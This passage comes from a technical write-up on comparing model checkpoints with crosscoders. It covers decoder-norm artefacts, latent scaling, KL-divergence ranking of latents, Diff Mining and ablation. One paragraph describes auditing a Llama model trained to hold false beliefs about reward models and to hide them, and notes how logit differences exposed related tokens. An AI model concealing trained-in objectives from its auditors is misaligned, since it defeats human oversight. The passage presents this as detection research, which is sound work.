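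The L1 and BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma differ just as much. In the BatchTopK dictionary, the highest-scoring chat-only latent responds to users who state something false. Its Δnorm is 0.953, so its base-model vector is about 9 percent as long as its chat-model vector. In the L1 dictionary, nearly 2,000 latents score 0.964 or higher. Extreme scores are therefore common in L1 dictionaries, and much of their size comes from the L1 penalty.

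### When one checkpoint has larger activations

A latent's norm score can also rise because one model has larger activations overall, whatever feature the latent represents. Minder and colleagues found this in Gemma, where the chat model has larger activations than the base model, which moved the whole distribution of Δnorm towards the chat side.

Suppose that every activation in the later checkpoint is g times as large as in the earlier one and nothing else has changed. The later decoder vectors must then be g times as long, so every shared latent has r = 1/g and

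$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{1}{2g}$$

Growth of 25 percent is enough to move a perfectly shared latent to 0.6, the edge of the shared band. Fivefold growth would move every such latent to 0.9, making the whole dictionary look new.

Smaller growth still affects which latents pass the cutoff. With g = 2, a latent passes the 0.9 cutoff if its earlier strength, after allowing for the growth, is up to 40 percent of its later strength instead of 20 percent. A latent that faded has to fall to 10 percent of its earlier strength, after the same allowance, to count as earlier-only. Growth therefore lengthens the list of apparent gains and shortens the list of apparent losses, which may partly explain why both Gemma dictionaries have more chat-only than base-only latents. An L1 penalty adds to this imbalance because it subtracts the same fixed amount from features in both checkpoints, and so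 removes more of them from the checkpoint with smaller activations.

It is unclear how much activations grow during pretraining and whether the growth is large enough to matter, and the answer may differ between models and layers. The growth between any two checkpoints is easy to measure by averaging the length of their activation vectors over the same text. If the averages differ, dividing each checkpoint's activations by its own average before training the crosscoder removes the problem. For an existing dictionary, dividing every latent's length ratio by the typical ratio among shared latents does nearly the same thing. Bayazit and colleagues list no such rescaling of activations among the training settings for their Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM crosscoders, so anyone ranking those dictionaries by decoder norm should apply this correction first.

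### Looking for the latent in the activations

Latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues adapted from a correction for sparse autoencoders, takes a candidate exclusive latent and asks how well it would explain the earlier checkpoint's activations if it were allowed to. It keeps the latent's activations and its later decoder vector fixed, multiplies them by a single number β, and chooses the β that brings the result closest to the earlier activations:

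$$\beta_j^{\text{early}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{early}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

The sum runs over n tokens. Dropping the indices for the latent and the checkpoint, and writing f_i and **h**_i for the values at token i, the sum expands to

$$\beta^2 \|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i) \;+\; \sum_i \|\mathbf{h}_i\|^2$$

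This is a parabola in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

The product **d**·**h**_i measures how far the activation extends along the latent's direction. If the activation's component in that direction were exactly the latent's contribution, the product would be f_i‖**d**‖² and β would be 1. If the activation had no component in that direction, β would be 0.

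In effect, β is the average over tokens of the amount present divided by the amount the latent supplies, with each token weighted by f_i², so strong activations dominate. If a latent is active at strength 1 on 990 tokens and at strength 10 on ten others, those ten count for slightly more than the 990 together. Tokens where the latent is inactive have no weight, so the test cannot detect anything present only on those tokens.

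A feature that is new to the later checkpoint should have an earlier β near zero, but it rarely reaches zero exactly, because other features overlap with the latent's direction and contribute to the product. To allow for this, Minder and colleagues compute a second β from the later checkpoint's activations, with the same latent activations and the same decoder vector, and take the ratio:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{early}}}{\beta_j^{\text{late}}}$$

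A value near 0 means the latent is exclusive to the later checkpoint, and a value near 1 means both checkpoints contain it equally.

For a worked example, take a latent that is active on 1,000 tokens, always at strength 1, with a decoder vector of length 1. In the later checkpoint, the concept is present on 950 of these tokens at strength α and absent from the other 50. In the earlier checkpoint, it is present at the same strength on only 190 of them. Then

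$$\beta^{\text{late}} = \alpha\,\frac{950}{1000} = 0.95\,\alpha, \qquad \beta^{\text{early}} = \alpha\,\frac{190}{1000} = 0.19\,\alpha, \qquad \nu = \frac{0.19}{0.95} = 0.2$$

The earlier checkpoint has the concept on a fifth as many of the latent's tokens as the later one, so ν is 0.2. But ν would also be 0.2 if the earlier checkpoint had the concept on all 950 tokens at a fifth of the strength. So ν alone doesn't distinguish a concept that the model has begun to apply to a few cases from one that it applies everywhere but weakly. Comparing the projections token by token would tell them apart.

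Taking the ratio reduces the effect of overlap but does not remove it. In the example, if overlap with other features adds 0.1α to both values of β, ν becomes 0.29/1.05, or about 0.28. A latent that was exactly at a cutoff of 0.2 would now fail it, even though the concept has not changed.

If activations grow overall between checkpoints, ν changes as well as the norm scores. When the later activations are twice as large throughout, a perfectly shared latent has a ν of 0.5 and looks half new. The same rescaling corrects both ν and the norm scores.

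### Telling the two artefacts apart

A high ν identifies a false candidate but doesn't explain why the crosscoder produced it. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation and on the reconstruction error.

A feature lost to Complete Shrinkage should turn up in the earlier reconstruction error. To look for it there, they replace **h** in the formula for β with the error that remains when every latent except j is used:

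$$\mathbf{y}_i = \mathbf{h}(x_i) - \Big(\sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_k + \mathbf{b}\Big)$$

Leaving out latent j keeps its contribution in this remainder. β should be about 1 in the later checkpoint, and the error ratio, ν^ε, is the earlier checkpoint's β divided by the later checkpoint's.

Under Latent Decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in the earlier checkpoint, so it should appear in that checkpoint's reconstruction. Replacing **h** with each checkpoint's full reconstruction gives the reconstruction ratio, ν^r.

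In the shrinkage example, the feature had strength 3 in the later checkpoint and 0.9 in the earlier one, and the crosscoder reconstructed it at 2 and 0. On the raw activations, β is 3/2 for the later checkpoint and 0.9/2 for the earlier one, so ν = 0.3. This is the true ratio of the two strengths, whereas the decoder norms gave a ratio of zero. All of the missing 0.9 is in the earlier checkpoint's error, so ν^ε is also 0.3 and ν^r is 0. In the decoupling example, both checkpoints had the concept at strength 2, and the crosscoder represented it with two one-sided latents. The earlier checkpoint's reconstruction contains all of the concept, so its error contains none of it.

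| Kind of latent | Error ratio ν^ε | Reconstruction ratio ν^r | Overall ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, 0.9 against 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Latent Decoupling | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are ideal values, and both artefacts occur in practice. In Gemma's L1 dictionary, error ratios among the chat-only latents reached about 0.5, and many of the reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of shared latents. Minder and colleagues also tested a smaller L1 dictionary that another team had trained on the same two models. About 18 percent of its 265 chat-only latents fell within the range covering the middle 95 percent of shared latents, and its error ratios were even higher.

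Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if ν^ε is below 0.2 and ν^r is below 0.5. A candidate that meets both conditions is a verified exclusive latent. The limits are conventions, but there is good reason for the second to be looser, because a reconstruction adds up about a hundred latents per token and some will overlap with the candidate's direction by chance. Among the 15 interpretable chat-only latents they list from the BatchTopK dictionary, ν^r runs from 0.06 to 0.43. A limit of 0.2 on ν^r would have discarded the latent with the highest value, which is for questions about the model's own experiences and preferences, the sort of thing chat training would add.

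To check the method, Minder and colleagues measured how much each scaled latent reduced the squared error in each model, and found that the ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with ν^ε and ν^r. When β comes from a least-squares fit, the reduction in squared error equals β²‖**d**‖²Σf_i², so the two kinds of ratio must largely agree. The correlation therefore confirms that the calculation was done correctly, but gives little evidence about whether a low ratio identifies something new.

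The error ratio has a similar limitation in a BatchTopK dictionary. With no penalty on length, training fits the earlier decoder vector by least squares to whatever the other latents leave unexplained, which is almost the same calculation as the one behind ν^ε. If training has converged on the squared error, then

$$\nu^{\varepsilon} \approx r \cos\theta$$

where r is the ratio of the lengths again and θ is the angle between the two decoder vectors. A latent that passes the norm cutoff has an r of at most 0.2, so it will nearly always pass the limit on ν^ε too. All 15 of the listed latents fit this pattern, with error ratios smaller in size than their r. For BatchTopK candidates, then, the reconstruction ratio is the part of the test that adds independent evidence.

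### How many candidates are false

Minder and colleagues ran latent scaling on the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for all five of their model pairs. For this comparison, they called a candidate false if its ν was above 0.6. The medical pair starts from Gemma's chat model, and the reasoning pair compares a small Qwen model before and after extended reinforcement learning.

| Pair | Crosscoder | Candidates (Δnorm ≥ 0.9) | False (ν > 0.6) | Latents below 0.2 | Latents below 0.4 |
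|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 | 201 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 |
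| Gemma 2 2B, medical | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 7 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 13 | 55 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns count latents for which ν^ε and ν^r are both below the threshold. These counts are best read as approximate, because Minder and colleagues don't define exactly which latents they searched. At a looser threshold of 0.8, the count for Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary is 3,269, which is more than the 3,176 top-ranked latents they compare elsewhere.

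Between half and nearly all of the L1 candidates are false. The rate is highest for the two narrow pairs, as expected if the penalty produces some false candidates in every comparison while the number of real ones depends on how much the model changed. In the reasoning pair, one of 59 candidates survived. The model also changes little between neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining, so almost all the candidates an L1 crosscoder finds there could be false.

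BatchTopK does much better, but its false rate was higher for the two Llama pairs (12 to 13 percent) than for Gemma (0.7 percent). The higher rate for Llama 3.1 8B may be partly due to measurement, since Minder and colleagues estimated β from 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for Gemma. The rate for the smaller Llama is uncertain because it comes from two latents out of only 17 candidates. Still, running the test on BatchTopK candidates is safer than assuming they will all pass.

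A ν cutoff of 0.6 is also lenient. A latent at 0.55 is not labeled "false", even though the earlier model has more than half as much of it as the later model. In Gemma's L1 dictionary, 1,044 candidates are not labeled false, but only 13 latents have both ratios below 0.2.

In an L1 dictionary, Δnorm is as unreliable for ranking model-exclusive latents as it is for counting them. One interpretable latent in Gemma's L1 dictionary is active when the model needs to reinterpret or clarify a user's request. It ranks 3,143rd of the 3,176 candidates by Δnorm, so someone reading from the top would almost certainly never reach it, but it ranks 54th by error ratio and 159th by reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues combine the two ratios by adding a latent's rank on each and sorting by the sum. The choice of ranking matters less in the BatchTopK dictionary, because Δnorm correlates well with both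 ratios (0.87 for ν^ε and 0.73 for ν^r). Ranking by Δnorm also identifies the latents that change behaviour most in the BatchTopK dictionary, but not in the L1 dictionary.

Latent scaling is computationally practical at this scale. For the Gemma pair, estimating β took about six hours on one H100 GPU, while training the crosscoder took about ten hours on an older A100. The formula needs only a few running totals for each latent, so one pass through the text can cover the whole dictionary, and the test doesn't have to be limited to latents that have passed a norm cutoff.

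### What a strict norm cutoff discards

Keeping only latents with a Δnorm of 0.9 or more would discard most of those that latent scaling picks out. In Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary, 301 latents have both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 meet the norm cutoff. At least 167 latents therefore pass the stricter activation test but fail the norm test. The number is probably nearer 250, because only about 50 of the 134 have a reconstruction ratio of 0.2 or less. The gap is proportionally wider for Llama 3.2 1B, with 137 latents below 0.2 and 17 above the norm cutoff.

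It is less certain what these latents are. Each one's decoder vector for the earlier model is more than a fifth as long as its vector for the later model, so the earlier model does something on the same tokens. If the relation ν^ε ≈ r cos θ holds, the two vectors must also point in different directions. With r at 0.5, an error ratio below 0.2 requires an angle of at least 66 degrees. In a fine-tuning comparison, such a latent deserves attention because it may mark a place where the chat model has put a new representation alongside or in place of an old one, but it isn't simply a feature that one model has and the other lacks.

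Applying a loose norm cutoff and then ranking by the reconstruction ratio, ν^r, would recover many of them. For example, lowering the Δnorm cutoff from 0.9 to 0.75 admits latents whose earlier vector is up to half as long as the later one, and sorting these by ν^r puts the most exclusive first. Sorting the longer list takes more computer time but no extra human time.

Fixed limits can also exclude latents that a person would want to see. In the L1 dictionary, Minder and colleagues describe a latent for sensitive ethical and political questions that call for a balanced answer. Its ν^ε is 0.197 and its ν^r is 0.590, so it just passes the first limit and fails the second. They include it because they had come across it earlier in the analysis and found it interesting. By their definition it is not chat-specific, since the base model's reconstruction contains much of it, but a reader can still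 learn something from it about how the chat model behaves.

### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Even a ν of zero does not show that a concept is new. The formula depends only on tokens where the latent is active, so it misses anything the earlier checkpoint does on other tokens.

Suppose the earlier checkpoint has a direction for formal legal language, which it uses on court judgments. The later checkpoint also uses this direction on news reports about trials. The crosscoder may learn one latent for the judgments, shared by both checkpoints, and another for the news reports. The earlier checkpoint never used the direction on the news reports, so the second latent has no earlier decoder vector, and the earlier activations contain none of the direction on that latent's tokens. Every ratio is therefore zero. The latent passes verification as exclusive, even though training only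 extended an old concept to new text.

If a candidate latent represents an old concept in a new place, the dictionary should also contain a near-parallel partner, a latent whose decoder vector in the earlier checkpoint points the same way as the candidate's vector in the later one. Minder and colleagues gave each of the 109 near-parallel pairs in the L1 dictionary a divergence score. They used the larger of the two latents' maximum activations as a reference and collected the tokens on which either latent exceeded 70 percent of it. The score is the share of these tokens on which the other latent stayed below 30 percent of the reference. A score near 0 suggests Latent Decoupling, and a score near 1 suggests an old direction applied to different text.

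The activations can also reveal old concepts that have no matching latent. A researcher can project the earlier checkpoint's activations onto the candidate's later decoder vector across a broad sample of text, including all the tokens on which the latent is inactive, and read the passages with the largest values. If these passages share an obvious theme, the direction probably already represented something in the earlier checkpoint. Reading the passages takes time, so this check makes sense only for latents close to the final shortlist.

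### Applying the test to pretraining

No published study appears to have used latent scaling on pretraining checkpoints, and all the false-candidate rates above come from fine-tuned models. The evidence from pretraining is encouraging but covers only decoder norms. Ge and colleagues found that short decoder vectors usually mark snapshots in which a feature is missing. Bayazit and colleagues compared RelDec with the effect of removing latents at each checkpoint. The rank correlation was above 0.9 in several comparisons but only 0.32 in one between two early Pythia checkpoints.

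Latent scaling is hard to apply to training checkpoints mainly because it cannot distinguish an old feature that has changed direction from a new one. Ranking by ν alone across the change in feature directions near step 1,000 in Pythia would therefore flag many old features as new. The norm score avoids this error because an old feature's decoder vector for the earlier checkpoint still has a large norm. A strict norm cutoff is worth keeping when the two checkpoints fall on either side of the change, even though it discards latents that would be worth examining in a fine-tuning comparison.

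Even together, the two tests can misclassify an old feature as new if it was weak in the earlier checkpoint and has since strengthened and changed direction. An L1 penalty removes the feature's earlier decoder vector, so the norm score marks it as new. Latent scaling doesn't correct the error, because it tests for the later direction, which is absent from the earlier checkpoint. This combination should be rare in fine-tuning, because most shared latents keep their direction. In Gemma's L1 dictionary, 90 percent of them have a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. The combination could be common early in pretraining, which is another reason to avoid the L1 penalty there.

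The linear classifiers that Ge and colleagues trained can close most of this gap, because a classifier can use any direction in the earlier activations to predict whether the latent is active. Training one for each of a few hundred surviving candidates is a small job. However, a classifier's success shows only that the earlier checkpoint had enough information to predict where the latent would be active. For example, an early checkpoint with no direction for nouns formed from verbs may still have separate detectors for endings such as "-ance" and "-tion", and a classifier that adds these up could predict the later latent quite well. Failure on a large sample is better evidence that the later checkpoint has something new.

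## Ranking latents by the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most

Another way to rank latents is to find the tokens where the two checkpoints' predictions differ most, then look for the latents responsible. Decoder norms and latent scaling are both based on activations, and a new feature in the activations may have little effect on the model's predictions. Both methods also leave out shared latents, even though training may have changed how the model uses them. No published study appears to have ranked crosscoder latents by prediction differences on pretraining checkpoints, and most of the evidence for the individual steps comes from fine-tuned models.

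### Measuring the difference at each token

Both checkpoints read the same text, and at each position each one assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{late}} \,\|\, p^{\text{early}}) = \sum_v p^{\text{late}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p^{\text{late}}(v)}{p^{\text{early}}(v)}$$

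The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the checkpoints agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. Suppose they make these predictions after "The octopi":

| Next token | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| have | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.529 |
| has | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.104 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.035 |

The contributions add up to 0.39. Swapping the two checkpoints gives 0.61, because KL is not symmetric. The direction matters more when one checkpoint assigns a token a probability near zero. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.3 and the other probabilities shrink proportionally, KL is 1.46 in the direction above and only 0.35 in the other. The direction above therefore favours tokens whose probability has risen from near zero in the later checkpoint, and the reverse favours tokens whose probability has fallen to near zero.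 Both directions use the same predictions, so it makes sense to compute both.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the choice by comparing each distribution with their average and taking the mean of the two KL values. With base-2 logarithms, it stays between 0 and 1. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) applies it to medical language models at successive checkpoints of continued pretraining. Most of the shift came within about the first 2 billion tokens. The study pooled the tokens in the models' written answers, so its figures measure overall word use and can't be used to identify individual positions where the models differ.

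Vocabularies can also contain dummy entries that never occur in real text. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) renormalises the distributions before computing KL so that these entries don't distort it.

### Over-representation

The simplest score for a latent compares how often it is active on high-divergence tokens with how often it is active overall:

$$O_j = \frac{\text{share of high-divergence tokens on which latent } j \text{ is active}}{\text{share of all tokens on which latent } j \text{ is active}}$$

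Suppose a sample has 1 million tokens and the 10,000 with the highest KL count as high-divergence. A latent is active on 1,000 tokens, or 0.1 percent of the sample. If its activity were unrelated to the divergence, about 10 of those 1,000 would be high-divergence tokens. If it is active on 200 high-divergence tokens, or 2 percent of them, it is over-represented by a factor of 20. The highest possible score here is 100, for a latent active only on high-divergence tokens.

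A latent can have a high score and still explain little of the total change. This one is active on only 2 percent of the high-divergence tokens, while a latent active on 15 percent of them and 5 percent of all tokens scores only 3. Both the score and the share of high-divergence tokens on which the latent is active are therefore worth recording.

Very rare latents can score highly by chance. A latent active on 20 tokens in the sample would match 0.2 high-divergence tokens on average by chance, so a single match gives it a score of 5. About 18 percent of such latents would get at least one match by luck. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, these lucky ones could fill the top of the ranking unless each latent must have a minimum number of matches, preferably from several documents.

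*Imprinting* (2026), a study of how a student model picks up behaviour from a teacher, uses the same ratio for classes of words and calls it enrichment. About 2 percent of positions counted as divergent. For a teacher that avoided harm, enrichment under a strict definition of divergence was 2.2 for function words such as "the" and 0.8 for content words. A latent that detects a function word could therefore score well above 1 without being new, so it is fairest to compare it with other latents active on the same kind of word.

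However, the word alone is a poor guide to where the models' predictions differ. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared predictions before and after reinforcement learning and found large shifts at only a small share of positions. "The" was among the most frequent words at those positions, but the two models agreed closely at the great majority of its occurrences. The difference depends on context, which a latent can describe better than a list of words.

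### The start of a chat model's reply

The predictions of base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the remaining layers of the Gemma chat model and compared the resulting predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. Across 512 conversations, the KL divergence was more than three times higher on the second through tenth response tokens than over the whole response. Because part of the chat model remained in place, this isn't a direct comparison of the complete base and chat models, but the result agrees with earlier work.

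This is likely because the first few words determine the kind of reply. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can continue it almost as well as a chat model can.

The 40 percent of chat-only latents that are active mainly on template tokens fit this account, since those tokens come just before the reply. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on template tokens only. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as did adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 top-ranked latents on every token.

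These findings show a weakness in the over-representation score, which only counts latents active at the position where the predictions differ. A latent active on a template token can change the reply several tokens later, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The simplest fix is to count a latent as present if it was active on any of the last ten or twenty tokens, but this also produces more accidental matches.

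### Attributing the difference to latents

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) directly estimate each latent's effect on the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. In a two-week project that they describe as preliminary, they trained a difference dictionary of about 18,000 latents on the middle layer of the Gemma base and chat models. They chose a token with high KL and, for each latent, calculated how quickly KL would fall if they added a little of the latent's decoder vector to the base model's activation. They then ranked the latents, starting with the one that gave the steepest fall.

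In one example, the chat model used the word "you" while refusing an inappropriate request. At the position of "you", the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When the quotation mark replaced "you", the base model translated the offending phrase in 92 percent of continuations, compared with 71 percent when "you" stayed. Adding the top-ranked latent raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL. This is good evidence that the ranking can find a relevant latent, though it comes from a single, hand-picked token.

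They also worked from latents to tokens. For a given latent, they collected the high-KL positions where it ranked in the top three and listed the words whose probability had changed most. For one latent, the word "concerns" repeatedly became less likely. They then tested this latent in a hybrid model with the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers. In one greeting, the hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42 percent of the time, and adding the latent reduced this to 2 percent. A latent that suppresses words is hard to recognise from the text that activates it, because the suppressed words may never appear there.

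The score measures what a latent could do if added, whether or not it is active on the token. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) distinguishes this from attribution, which also accounts for how active the latent was. Suppose latent A would lower KL by 0.4 per unit of activation but is inactive, while latent B would lower it by 0.1 per unit and is active at strength 5. The score ranks A higher, but A's attribution is 0 and B's is 0.5 (0.1 × 5). Attribution is therefore better for explaining a difference that already exists.

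A crosscoder version follows from the two decoder vectors. If **g** is the gradient of KL with respect to the earlier checkpoint's activation, then

$$A_j(x) = -f_j(x)\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\right)\cdot \mathbf{g}(x)$$

estimates how much KL would fall if the earlier checkpoint represented the latent as the later one does. Dividing by the KL at that token gives the latent's estimated share of the difference. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole change, which is often untrue for large changes. Integrated gradients, a refinement that averages the gradient along the way, reduces the error.

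This formula has a more serious problem when the two checkpoints fall on either side of the turn in feature directions, because the earlier checkpoint's upper layers may not respond sensibly to a direction from after the turn. The calculation can run in the later checkpoint instead, by estimating how much closer its predictions would move to the earlier ones if the latent were removed:

$$A_j'(x) = f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}^{\text{late}}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{late}} \,\|\, p^{\text{early}})$$

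This uses each direction only in the model it came from. It remains untested, but it needs no more computation than the first version.

### What replaces the template in pretraining

Pretraining text has no chat template to show where a reply begins, so the important positions have to be identified from the models' predictions. The closest evidence on where these positions lie is *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), which compared Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The study measured KL divergence between runs at matching checkpoints, on 4,662 tokens of text.

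Until about step 16, all the models predicted nearly uniformly. From then until step 256, their predictions became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, even though all of them were improving. After step 2,000, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models' hardly did.

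During the first two phases, KL varied little across contexts. If the same is true between checkpoints of one run, ranking positions by KL will be nearly arbitrary in those phases. The first pair of checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared, at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, corresponds to roughly steps 64 and 500. The earlier checkpoint probably makes little use of context, so its predictions would differ from the later one's almost wherever context helps. Over-representation should be more informative for pairs after step 2,000.

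Pretraining text has one advantage over a chat comparison in that it supplies the correct next token. The change in a token's loss between the checkpoints is

$$\Delta L = \ln p^{\text{early}}(x_{\text{next}}) - \ln p^{\text{late}}(x_{\text{next}})$$

If the text continues "The octopi have", the loss changes by −0.59. A negative value means the later checkpoint predicts the real text better, whereas KL can be large whether the prediction improved or got worse. But the loss is noisier because it depends on a single token, which may itself be surprising. One way to combine the two measures is to rank by KL, then separate the positions where the loss fell from those where it rose.

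In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested how much per-token losses reveal about learning. They trained a three-layer model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, recorded the loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps, and grouped tokens whose losses fell in similar ways. The groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer but did not separate tokens that required carrying a 1 from those that didn't. Even in the best group, only 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry.

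Carrying was hidden because each digit depends on several skills, and the loss adds up their effects. Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each loss change according to the directions in which the model's weights had moved. The best group was now 97 percent carries. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups for particular grammatical constructions, while the plain losses showed sudden changes only very early in training.

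KL adds effects together in the same way, so a set of high-divergence tokens can mix several things the model learned. Latents may help separate them, since several latents can be over-represented on the same set, each on a different part of it. Splitting the loss by weight directions separates them more directly, but it requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues used it only on very small models.

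### Diff Mining: ranking words without a dictionary

Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed for fine-tuned models, ranks the tokens in the vocabulary and needs no dictionary of latents. It compares logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each token v in each context x, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{late}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{early}}(x)$$

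The simplest version uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 random web documents. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then returns the 100 tokens recorded most often.

Logits reveal changes that barely affect KL. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, this adds less than 0.0005 to KL, but the word's logit rises by about 4.6 relative to other words' logits. A model trained to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word "smile" still had raised logits for "selfies" and "photos" on unrelated text.

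Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper on narrow fine-tuning. The lens lists tokens based on the average difference in activations at the start of random text. The test models were trained on false facts about baking cakes, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary pretraining text to dilute the signal. At every mixture, a larger share of the tokens Diff Mining returned were relevant, and an AI agent investigating the models described their training better when it had the Diff Mining list.

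A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that another team had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one of them, was among the 100 tokens raised most at 14.9 percent of positions, compared with about 0.1 percent for a random token in a vocabulary of 100,000. The list of tokens needed interpretation because it also contained digits, prepositions and "XYZ".

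The results depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text they included colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and with school mathematics problems they included "odds", which matched a belief about probability. For a pretraining comparison, sampling from each kind of text in the training data is therefore better than relying on web pages alone.

The list can also be used to check the latents. If a word is near the top and no shortlisted latent relates to it, the dictionary may have missed something or an earlier filter may have removed it. The reader can then collect the positions where that word's logit rose and compute how over-represented each latent is there. Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorisation to group words that rise together, which separated cake terms from programming terms in a model trained on both. Scoring latents separately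 for each group could help with the mixing of skills described above, though nobody appears to have tried it.

### When high divergence is misleading

A checkpoint may simply have become more confident. Doubling every logit, for example, sharpens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which gives a KL of 0.09 although the order of the options hasn't changed. The same doubling raises Diff Mining's score most for words that were already likely, so its list would fill with ordinary predictions. Confidence can change a great deal during pretraining. Rescaling the earlier checkpoint's logits before ranking, by the single factor that minimises average KL, removes the part of the difference that is the same everywhere.

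Other differences are real but arbitrary. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds disagreed most on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns and verbs, and that their disagreement on rare tokens was greater at the end of training than at the start. Two checkpoints may differ just as arbitrarily on a rare surname. Discarding rare tokens would still be a mistake, because new factual knowledge also shows up there. When several seeds are available, as for the smaller Pythia models, the KL divergence between seeds at the later checkpoint gives a baseline. The most promising positions are those where the two checkpoints differ much more than the seeds do.

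Some of the largest differences are also trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) divides KL by the sum of the two models' entropies, a measure of their uncertainty, to favour positions where both models are confident and disagree. When it compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the highest-scoring tokens mostly marked formatting habits, such as whether to begin a heading with hash signs or bold type. These habits are easy to learn and produce confident predictions, so they can outrank subtler changes. In pretraining, spacing, markup and code indentation could have the same effect. Grouping the high-divergence tokens before scoring latents would keep any one habit from dominating the ranking.

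A ranking based on outputs cannot find a change that has no effect on the sampled text. The same study examined a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. The assumption appeared on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of 1,000 ordinary user prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those 57 the original and fine-tuned models showed no significant difference. A feature that forms during pretraining before later layers begin to use it would be even harder to find, because no text would reveal it in the predictions. A low score for over-representation or attribution is therefore a poor reason to discard a verified exclusive latent. These scores are more useful for adding latents that the norm ranking missed and for deciding which verified latents to read first.

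## Measuring a latent's causal effect on behaviour

A latent can be active exactly where two checkpoints' predictions differ without causing any of the difference. To test for a causal effect, a researcher can remove the latent, run the model again and measure what changes. Bayazit and colleagues did this on pretraining checkpoints, using a gradient-based estimate to cover the whole dictionary. Minder and colleagues instead added sets of latents to a base model's activations and measured how much of the fine-tuned chat model's behaviour this reproduced.

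### Removing one latent from one prompt

Zero-ablation means setting a latent's activation to zero and leaving everything else alone. The usual procedure is to run checkpoint c up to the crosscoder's layer, subtract the latent's contribution,

$$\mathbf{h}^{c}(x) \;\to\; \mathbf{h}^{c}(x) - f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{c}$$

and run the remaining layers on the result. The other latents and the reconstruction error stay in place, so any change in the output comes from removing this one vector.

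Bayazit and colleagues measure the change on minimal pairs. Each prompt has one correct next token and one specific wrong one, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi". Their measure is

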